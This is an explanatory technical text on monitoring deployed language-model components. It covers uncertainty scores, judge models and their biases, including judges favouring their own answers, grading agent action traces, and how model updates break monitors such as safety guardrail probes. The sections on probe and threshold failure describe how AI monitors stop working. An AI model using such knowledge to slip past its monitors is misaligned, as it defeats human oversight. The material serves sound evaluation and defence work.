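A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. With ten samples, the maximum entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, reached when all ten answers differ in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are easier to compare. After this division, the lamp question scores 0.45.

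The method requires ten extra calls for each question, plus the comparisons. If each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group, in both directions, ten answers take from 18 checks if they all match to 90 if they all differ. The method also depends on the sampling settings. If randomness is set to zero, the model returns nearly the same answer every time, so the entropy is close to zero for every question.

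Grouping by meaning can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. It also treats all differences equally, so an even split between "14 days" and "15 days" scores the same as one between "14 days" and "never". *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that also uses how similar the answers are, and reports that it did better than existing scores on 24 combinations of model and dataset.

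Ten samples can also miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025) found that the discrete version with ten samples underestimates the entropy they measured with 100 samples and token probabilities. They adapt a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples contain k meanings, and f₁ of those meanings occur only once, the estimated total is kn / (n − f₁). For ten samples that split 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, this gives 50/7, or about seven meanings instead of five. In their tests, two estimates of this kind ranked above all but one of the other text-only methods at flagging wrong answers.

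A 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old, on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer. The researchers withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The shop sends its return policy with each question, so its model's remaining errors may be of a different kind.

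### Agreement between samples

A simpler score compares the answer the customer will receive with m further samples and averages the similarities:

agreement = (1/m) × Σ similarity(answer, sample_j)

The similarity can be 1 for a match in meaning and 0 otherwise, or it can be a score between 0 and 1 from a model that compares texts. Like discrete semantic entropy, this method needs only text, and it requires m extra calls.

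Semantic entropy scores a question, while agreement scores a single answer to it. The lamp question has a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats whichever answer the shop sends. The agreement is 0.5 if the shop sends "30 days" and five of ten further samples match, but 0.2 if it sends "60 days" and two match. Agreement is therefore better for deciding whether to send a particular answer, and semantic entropy is better for finding questions that the model handles unreliably. Both suit short factual questions with one right answer.

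### Errors that repeat in every sample

Suppose the shop has cut its return period to 14 days but the model still answers "30 days" in all ten samples. There is one meaning with a share of 1, so

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0

and the agreement is 1. Ten correct answers would give exactly the same scores. Any score of this kind depends only on how the samples compare with each other, and the true return period is not part of that comparison. More samples don't help if the model keeps giving the same answer.

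Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit how far a monitor can reduce the error rate. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, giving the same answer in every sample. It gets the other 100 wrong, and for 40 of those it gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Withholding every answer with an entropy above zero leaves 940 answers, of which 40, or 4.3%, are wrong. No stricter threshold can separate those 40 from the correct answers, because all 940 have zero entropy.

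Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims. They focus on what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

As language models get larger, self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, may make up a growing share of their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method in its tests had great difficulty detecting self-consistent errors. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) found that a small model, Gemma3-1B, also gave consistent wrong answers on standard benchmarks and that its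 semantic entropy stayed near zero, though the study used only 20 to 50 questions per test.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a consistent error if the model gives its own answer a low probability. Under ordinary sampling, however, a low-probability answer rarely appears in every sample. A meaning with a total probability of 0.7 appears in all of ten samples only 3% of the time, so ten matching samples indicate that the meaning has a high probability. If the exact wording still has a low probability, that mostly shows that the model could have phrased the answer differently.

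A second model is more promising because it may not make the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that different models disagreed more about the wrong answers than about the right ones, even among the 5% of answers that varied least between samples. But if the shop's instructions still contain the old return period, a second model that reads them will probably repeat it.

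### Stated confidence

A monitor can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in an answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. This method needs only the model's text output. It requires no extra call if the model gives the rating along with its answer, and one extra call if the monitor requests the rating afterwards.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the internal signal was the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135, so one explains about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48, but such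 averages are of little use for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Many models gave nearly the same confidence score every time, often 8 or 10, so the scores were almost useless for ranking answers. Models trained to follow instructions were also worse calibrated than their base models, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 29 percentage points, compared with 19. Adding criticism or praise to the prompt could raise the stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal signal.

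Stated confidence may still be useful when it correlates poorly with token probabilities, because token probabilities can also be wrong. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence directly against whether answers were correct. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a monitor rejects the least confident ones. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, and a random one averages 0. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. The shop would therefore have to test stated confidence on the model it rents.

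### Probes on internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues built one as a comparison for semantic entropy. They took the activations h of the final layer for questions with known answers and fitted a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h − b))

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. In use, the probe needs no extra model calls, but it requires access to the activations and a few hundred labeled answers. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training questions per dataset. Their probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and used it on another.

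Because a probe learns from labels, it can in principle learn to detect some errors that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* showed that adding activations from a second model improved detection of such errors in three model families. A probe is specific to one version of its model, as are the stored activations of the van's detector.

| Method | What the monitor must read | Extra model calls per answer | Tasks it suits |
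|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the generated tokens | None | Short answers in a fixed form |
| Semantic entropy | Text of the samples, with token probabilities optional | About 10, plus comparisons | Factual questions with one right answer |
| Sample agreement | Text of the answer and the samples | 5 to 10, plus comparisons | Factual questions, and single claims in long text |
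| Stated confidence | Text | None or one | Tasks on which a test has shown that it works for this model |
| Activation probe | Activations, and labeled answers beforehand | None | A steady stream of similar questions |

The shop gets only text, so it can use discrete semantic entropy, sample agreement and stated confidence. Access to token probabilities can change, however. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published.

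### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Confidence scores designed for short answers work poorly on long ones. If a model writes ten biographies of the same person, hardly any two will contain exactly the same facts, so they rarely imply each other. If none do, semantic entropy puts each biography in its own group and returns 2.30 nats, whether the biographies are accurate or not. Even a meaningful score for the whole text wouldn't show which sentence is wrong.

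Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared ways of scoring smaller parts. A language model first splits the answer into claims, each stating a single fact. The monitor then samples further answers to the original request and scores each claim by how strongly they support it:

score(claim) = (1/m) × Σ P(sample_j implies the claim)

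The experiments covered five models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o, with requests for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. Ten further samples were drawn for each answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best version of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, compared with whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
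| Claims, turned into questions for the model | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences, compared with whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Sentences are harder to score because a sentence often contains several claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong. In the biographies Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote, 72% of the claims were right, but only 46% of the sentences were.

Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method that turns claims into questions and used it on biographies written by GPT-4. Bouchard and colleagues explain its weakness with the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian and a writer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, and varied replies to it don't indicate an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead reveals the expected answer.

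A monitor can use claim scores to remove doubtful claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. At those rates, filtering 1,000 claims would remove about 230 of the 280 wrong ones, but also about 270 of the 720 correct ones. That loss may be acceptable in a biography, but an answer about refunds could lose a condition that the customer needs.

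The best claim scores also indicated the quality of a whole biography better than semantic entropy did. The average of the claim scores had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims, depending on the model, while semantic entropy over the whole texts had 0.31 to 0.47. Length-normalized token probability varied even more, with a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.03 for both Gemini models. The researchers couldn't calculate it for Llama-4 because the interface they used did not return token probabilities.

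Checking claims takes a lot of computation. An answer with 25 claims and ten samples needs 250 comparisons, in addition to generating the ten samples and making the call that splits the text into claims. However, using more than five samples improved the scores very little. The published figures also depend on labels from Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the five models under test, which compared each claim with a Wikipedia article.

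### Questions with several answers or several meanings

Most of these scores are based on the assumption that variation means doubt. Goloburda and colleagues tested what happens when variation has another cause. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks information a person would need to answer it, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

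If a model names each of the two factions half the time, its semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though both answers are correct. Token probabilities also fall, because the probability is split between the two answers. Unclear questions cause the opposite error, making uncertainty scores too low. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. For example, a customer who has bought a mattress and a book might ask "Can I send it back?" and get ten matching answers about the book, even if they meant the mattress.

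The researchers tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the average PRR for four of them.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density, which combines samples and token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
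| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods lost accuracy in both harder settings. Semantic density did best on questions with one right answer, but it did worse than plain token probability on questions with several.

A high uncertainty score can have different causes, so a monitor needs another signal to decide whether to withhold an answer or ask the customer what she means. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous. Adding the classifier's predictions improved error detection, often as much as adding the true ambiguity labels did. The shop could train such a classifier on its own customers' questions without access to the vendor's model.

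### Tests with exact answers, and the effect of reasoning

In most studies of long text, a person or a model judges whether each part is right, and mistakes in those judgments distort the results. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv avoid this in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) by using SALT, a benchmark whose long answers a program can compute exactly. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, working out what a piece of code returns and listing all the animals mentioned in a passage. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro.

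Scores based on token probabilities were better than stated confidence in calibration and ranking. But even these scores ranked single items poorly, such as one number in a matrix. For many models, the AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The scores ranked whole lines, such as a row of the matrix, considerably better. A monitor could therefore direct a person to a doubtful row more reliably than to a doubtful number.

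The way SALT marks answers may explain part of this weakness. It compares items by position, so if a model leaves out one letter of a long DNA sequence, most of the later letters count as wrong even though the model translated them correctly. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible comparison, which changed the results for some tasks.

They also compared models with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Reasoning increased the share of correct items by 78% and reduced calibration error by 61%, but it lowered the AUROC by 23%. These changes are relative, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.62. Calibration improved because accuracy rose, since a model that is always highly confident becomes better calibrated when it is right more often.

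The ranking is probably worse because the model now makes its uncertain decisions in the intermediate steps. Amit and colleagues scored only the final answer. Once the model has written "so the total is 135", it will repeat 135 in the final answer with a probability close to 1, whether or not the total is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that reasoning makes token probabilities overconfident in models that answer questions about images.

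This is a problem for token scores in particular. If a monitor samples ten complete answers, each with its own reasoning, errors in the reasoning can still lead to different answers. The SALT comparison covered token scores and stated confidence, so it doesn't show how well sampling methods work. Goloburda and colleagues left reasoning models out of their tests of ambiguity.

### Scores that don't carry over to another subject

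A score that works on one subject may work much less well on another, even with the same model. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, claim scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash had an AUROC of 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 on science and geography. The best score to use can also change. Amit and colleagues ranked scores by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The ranking on SALT was fairly similar to the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition (correlation 0.68 at the level of whole lines), but had little in common with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

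The shop therefore needs to test a threshold chosen on delivery questions separately on refund questions. This test requires both right and wrong answers, and wrong answers accumulate slowly. If employees check 40 answers a week and 5% are wrong, they find two errors a week, so collecting 50 takes about six months. The vendor may have replaced the model by then. The shop can speed this up by writing test questions whose answers it knows, including some about recently changed policies, where a confident but outdated answer is most likely.

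## Using judge models to estimate the quality of generated text

A judge model, usually another language model, grades the component's output. If the online shop's model gives the same outdated return period in every sample, scores that compare samples can't detect the error, but a judge model that has the current returns policy can.

Each month, the shop could draw 5,000 answers at random and send each one to the judge with the customer's question, the policy and a rubric listing what a good answer must do. The rubric might require every deadline and cost to match the policy. The judge returns "pass" or "fail" for each answer, and the share that pass is a performance proxy.

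Other rubrics use points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Turning such scores into a pass rate requires deciding, for example, whether a 5 for completeness can make up for a 2 for accuracy.

Without the policy, the judge can rely only on general information about shops. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. Judges that have only a reference answer mark down correct answers that the reference leaves out. The shop also needs to update the judge's copy of the policy separately, so that the judge doesn't use the same outdated information as the model.

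### From a pass rate to a share of good answers

Let θ be the true share of good answers, s the chance that a good answer passes and α the chance that a bad one passes. The pass rate q is then

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose 88% of the shop's answers pass, with good answers passing 95% of the time and bad ones 30%. The true share of good answers is then (0.88 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 89%. If the model's mistakes become more plausible and bad answers pass 60% of the time, the same 88% pass rate implies that only (0.88 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 80%, of answers are good. The share of bad answers has risen from 11% to 20% without changing the pass rate.

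The hospital used this same calculation to estimate its share of ill patients under label shift, with the shadow on the X-ray instead of a judge's verdict. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

An uncorrected pass rate also understates changes in quality. With the original error rates, a fall in good answers from 89% to 70% lowers the pass rate only from 88% to 75.5%, because each one-point change in the share of good answers changes the pass rate by s − α, or 0.65 points. If bad answers pass 60% of the time, the pass rate changes by only 0.35 points.

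The correction needs enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend products that a catalogue doesn't contain. For one catalogue, people had found only three such products for measuring the judge's errors, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### How often judges agree with people

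Judge models agree with people most often on short factual questions with a known answer. Goloburda and colleagues gave their judge the correct answers and had a person check 50 outputs per model for each type of question, and the person agreed with the judge 98% to 100% of the time. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, a reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts. Perfect agreement on 50 cases is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

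High agreement can still leave the pass rate far from the truth. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. Both had the official answers. Per 1,000 answers, the results were:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 108 | 271 |

The judge's verdict matched the human verdict on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge passed 62.1% of them, while people accepted 72.0%. It passed 85% of the answers people accepted and 3% of those they rejected. Many of the accepted answers it failed were accurate but not specific enough to pass.

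Judges also had trouble telling complete answers from incomplete ones in *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), which used 330 answers drawn from documents. The best judge, a 2024 model, matched the human grades 68.7% of the time on a strict measure and 83.9% on a looser one that counted "incomplete" and "correct" as the same grade.

Experts may disagree with each other even more. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar-exam essay scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The judges came close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a score that no examiner gave. The examiner who gave a 1 objected that the essay left out the decisive section of the law. One essay is weak evidence about judges in general, but it shows that the correction can fail because s and α have no single true value when experts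 disagree about which answers are good.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that merging conflicting human ratings into one label can lead developers to choose a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. The shop can prevent some disagreement among raters by stating in its rubric whether an answer fails if it omits a condition, such as the need to keep the receipt.

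### Preference for a model's own answers

Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. The same eight models then ranked all the answers without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same text, a model's result in this comparison does not improve just because it writes good answers.

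All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This preference remained when the researchers removed the rubric, and it weakened by only 0.09 places when they revealed which model wrote each answer. In simulated conversations with patients, the preference was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

This measure compares the judges with each other, not with doctors, so it doesn't show how often the preference led to a medically wrong ranking. A model may favor its own answer because of the style, or because it makes the same factual errors when judging as when answering. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites other biases, including higher scores for longer texts and for wording to which the judge assigns high probability. In an experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when they answered unrelated questions.

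The shop should choose a judge from a different vendor. A different model from the same vendor may not be enough, since studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also prefer other models in their own family. A constant preference does limited harm to a monitor, because it raises s and α and the correction accounts for both. But if the preference changes, for example because the vendor installs a model whose style the judge rates more highly, the pass rate can rise without any improvement in the answers.

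### Judges that can't solve the task

Without an answer key, a judge model has to work out whether an answer is right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models as judges of each other's multiple-choice answers, without a key. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images, the models answered only 27% to 64% of the questions correctly. As a judge on this set, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones. This doesn't prove that the judge failed because it couldn't solve the questions, since image questions differ from text questions in more than difficulty.

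A judge's overall accuracy can hide this weakness. On the text-only benchmark MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 80.5% accurate.

Choi and colleagues also calculated whether using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy, compared with having people check a random sample of answers. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, measuring the judge's errors took four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges had an advantage over human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, though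 a judge did have an advantage on an easier benchmark.

### Why the error rates need fresh labels

Measuring s and α once and reusing them saves money on human labels, but it works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about every model and in every period. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, s − α for one judge was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones.

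Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' pass rates with the same judge error rates widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The interval was misleading because it accounted for sampling error but not for the fact that the judge's error rates differed between the two models.

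The shop faces the same problem whenever its vendor changes the model, and it must also estimate new error rates when it changes the judge. Even with the same model and judge, a new returns policy or a new type of question can change which mistakes the judge misses. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates with intervals and making weaker claims when s − α is small.

### Combining human labels with machine grades

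Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating s and α separately. As in the sequential test described earlier, it corrects the judge's overall pass rate by the average gap between people's grades and the judge's on a random sample that both have graded. A refined version, usually written PPI++, starts from the human labels and adds an adjustment:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the checked answers)

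The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades match the human grades. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. The ordinary version of the method sets λ to 1.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the correction with s and α. The table applies the published variance formulas to the shop, with 5,000 machine grades, 200 human labels and the judge's original error rates. Employees who check 40 answers a week need five weeks to produce the 200 labels.

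| Method | 95% interval around an estimate of 89% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 4.3 points |
| Correction with s and α | ± 5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ± 3.4 points |

The correction with s and α is less precise than ignoring the judge. The best version of prediction-powered inference is about as precise as using 320 human labels without a judge. This gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect from 5,000 extra grades.

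Lee and colleagues also defend the correction for a different reason. They argue that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of good answers has changed since the human labels were collected. Suppose the shop collected its labels when 89% of answers were good, and the true share then falls to 70% while s and α stay the same. The pass rate is now 75.5%, which the correction adjusts to 70%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old difference of about one point and gives 77%.

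That advantage depends on s and α staying the same, which Fiedler's biology results give reason to doubt. With labels from a random sample of the current month's answers, the shop avoids both problems and can use the more precise method. It should also check each important type of question separately, since the judge may be good at assessing answers about delivery times but poor at assessing those about refund rules.

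Semi-supervised evaluation combines labeled and unlabeled data differently. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the scores several classifiers give to each case. Cases from different classes tend to have different patterns of scores. The method fits a statistical distribution to the scores for each class, using the few labeled cases to identify the classes and the many unlabeled ones to help estimate the shape of each distribution. It then estimates the missing labels and uses them to calculate accuracy or another measure.

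With 20 to 100 labeled cases and 1,000 unlabeled ones, the average error was about a fifth of the error from labels alone. Refitting the model on resampled data can provide an interval. The labeled and unlabeled cases must come from the same distribution, and the experiments covered classification tasks, not free text. To try the method, the shop would need several judges that return scores, and it would treat good and bad answers as the classes.

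### What users' reactions leave out

Customers provide free signals of quality when they click a thumbs-down button, repeat a question or ask for a member of staff. These signals arrive within minutes, but they measure customers' reactions, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right.

In a hypothetical month, a model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. Of the 500 customers who get wrong answers, 400 believe them, and only 10 of the other 100 click thumbs-down. Another 30 customers click thumbs-down because the model correctly refused them a refund, so only 10 of the 40 clicks are about wrong answers. If the model gives another 500 wrong answers that customers believe, the number of clicks stays at 40.

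Counting retries misses customers who give up after one bad answer and includes people who just have a further question. Counting requests for staff misses customers who can't wait or don't know they can ask, and the count also falls if the shop makes the button harder to find. A sudden rise in any of these signals is a good reason to check the conversations behind it, but the shop still needs a random sample to estimate how many answers are wrong.

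### Grading a sequence of actions

A judge that reads only a model's final reply can miss mistakes in the steps that led to it. Suppose the shop now lets its model look up orders and issue refunds. A customer asks for a refund, and the model correctly replies that the money is on its way, but it issued the refund before checking that the order belonged to this customer. The judge will pass the reply, though the same mistake could later send money to a stranger. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) makes this point about programming agents, which can reach a correct result through fragile or poorly grounded steps.

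The shop therefore has to record each step, including the tool used, its inputs and its result. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge reads such a record and states whether the model chose and ordered its tools reasonably, used the results correctly and completed the task. *GroundEval* (2026) grades observable actions instead of the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. An ordinary program can check some rules without a judge, such as that the identity check must come before the refund and that the shop must pay only once.

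Comparing the record with one ideal sequence is too strict, because the model might look up the order before the policy or the other way round, and both can be fine. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes existing evaluators for penalizing valid alternatives in this way. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) grades efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity without a reference sequence. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has the grader label each step +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A reasonable attempt that fails because a tool times out usually gets a 0, so the component isn't penalized for an outside fault.

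Pass rates for steps and for whole sequences can differ widely. If each of ten steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, only 82% of sequences are free of errors. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly fails 3% of good steps, it will find at least one fault in 26% of perfect ten-step sequences. The shop therefore needs human labels for both single steps and whole sequences, and has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

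## How model updates invalidate monitors

Thresholds, calibration curves, stored activations and reference data are specific to one version of a component, as are a judge model's error rates, so they all need updating when the component changes. A monitor keeps producing numbers after an update, but the numbers don't show that their meaning has changed.

### What belongs in an update history

An update history is a dated record of every change that can affect a component's outputs. It should cover:

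- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the training data
- preprocessing, such as the way the lender fills in a missing income
- the decision threshold, such as the default probability above which the lender refuses a loan
- numerical precision, because quantization stores weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run
- a language model's prompt, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use
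- the version name that a vendor reports

A version number for the weights isn't enough to track updates to a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other things a vendor can change without changing the weights, including safety filters, retrieval, tool access and the routing of requests between models.

### Which monitors survive which updates

The table is a synthesis based on the data each monitor uses. "Check" means comparing confidence with correctness on labeled cases that were not in the new version's training data. "New threshold" means running the new version on stored ordinary inputs and choosing the cut-off that restores the intended false-alarm rate. "Refit" means computing the new version's activations for the stored training inputs and refitting the monitor to them.

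| Update | Drift test on inputs | Calibrated confidence | Feature-distance monitor or probe | Judge model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or training data | Valid, but new training data may call for a new reference | Check, and refit if it is off | Refit | Measure error rates again |
| Preprocessing | Valid on raw inputs, new reference for processed ones | Check | Refit | Measure again |
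| Decision threshold | Valid | Probabilities valid, accuracy estimates need recalculating | Valid | Rarely applies |
| Numerical precision | Valid | Check | New threshold, and refit if the ranking is worse | Measure again |
| Prompt, documents or tools | Valid on users' questions | Check | New threshold, and refit if the ranking is worse | Measure again, with the new documents |
| Unknown vendor change | Valid | Check | Treat as new weights | Measure again |

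A drift test on inputs remains valid after a model update because it doesn't use the component's weights. The PSI of applicants' incomes is the same whichever version of the predictor is running. A test on embeddings also remains valid if they come from an independent encoder, but not if they come from the component's own layers. However, an update may change how much an alarm matters. If the delivery company trains its next detector on images taken at dusk, a rise in such images is less of a worry.

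An update can break calibration without changing accuracy or ranking. Suppose the lender's old predictor gave a group of applicants a confidence of 0.90 and was right about 90% of them. The new one is right about the same applicants but gives the group a confidence of 0.97. With the old calibration curve, CBPE now overestimates accuracy in this group by seven points. The lender can detect this without waiting a year for new outcomes by running the new version on old loans with known outcomes, provided those loans were kept out of the training data.

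Changing only the decision threshold leaves the probabilities calibrated but changes which loans are flagged. It also changes who gets a loan, and therefore which applicants will ever have a label.

A probe computes a score w·h + b from the model's activations h, using weights w learned before the update. If the update adds the same vector δ to the activations for every input, every score shifts by w·δ. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place and has to be reset. If the update rotates the activations, w no longer points in the useful direction, so the ranking gets worse and the probe has to be refitted.

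### How probes fare after fine-tuning and quantization

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this directly on two open language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained probes on the original models to classify prompts, for example as harmful or as containing personal data, then froze the probes and measured their AUROC again after twelve kinds of model update. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

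| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the main weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The drops also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of the cases for personal data dropped by at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the activations usually still contained the information, but in a different direction.

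*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that safety fine-tuning damaged probes far more than quantization did. In one test, fine-tuning on just 256 examples lowered standard probes' scores by 8.1 points. Smaller numerical changes had almost no effect in Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which varied the numerical precision and the number of requests the hardware processes together. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed, and accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points.

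A monitor's old threshold can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores followed a bell curve, an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would cause this increase. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria.

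The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first phase, but in only two of nine in the second, where it fell by at least half in another. The phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference.

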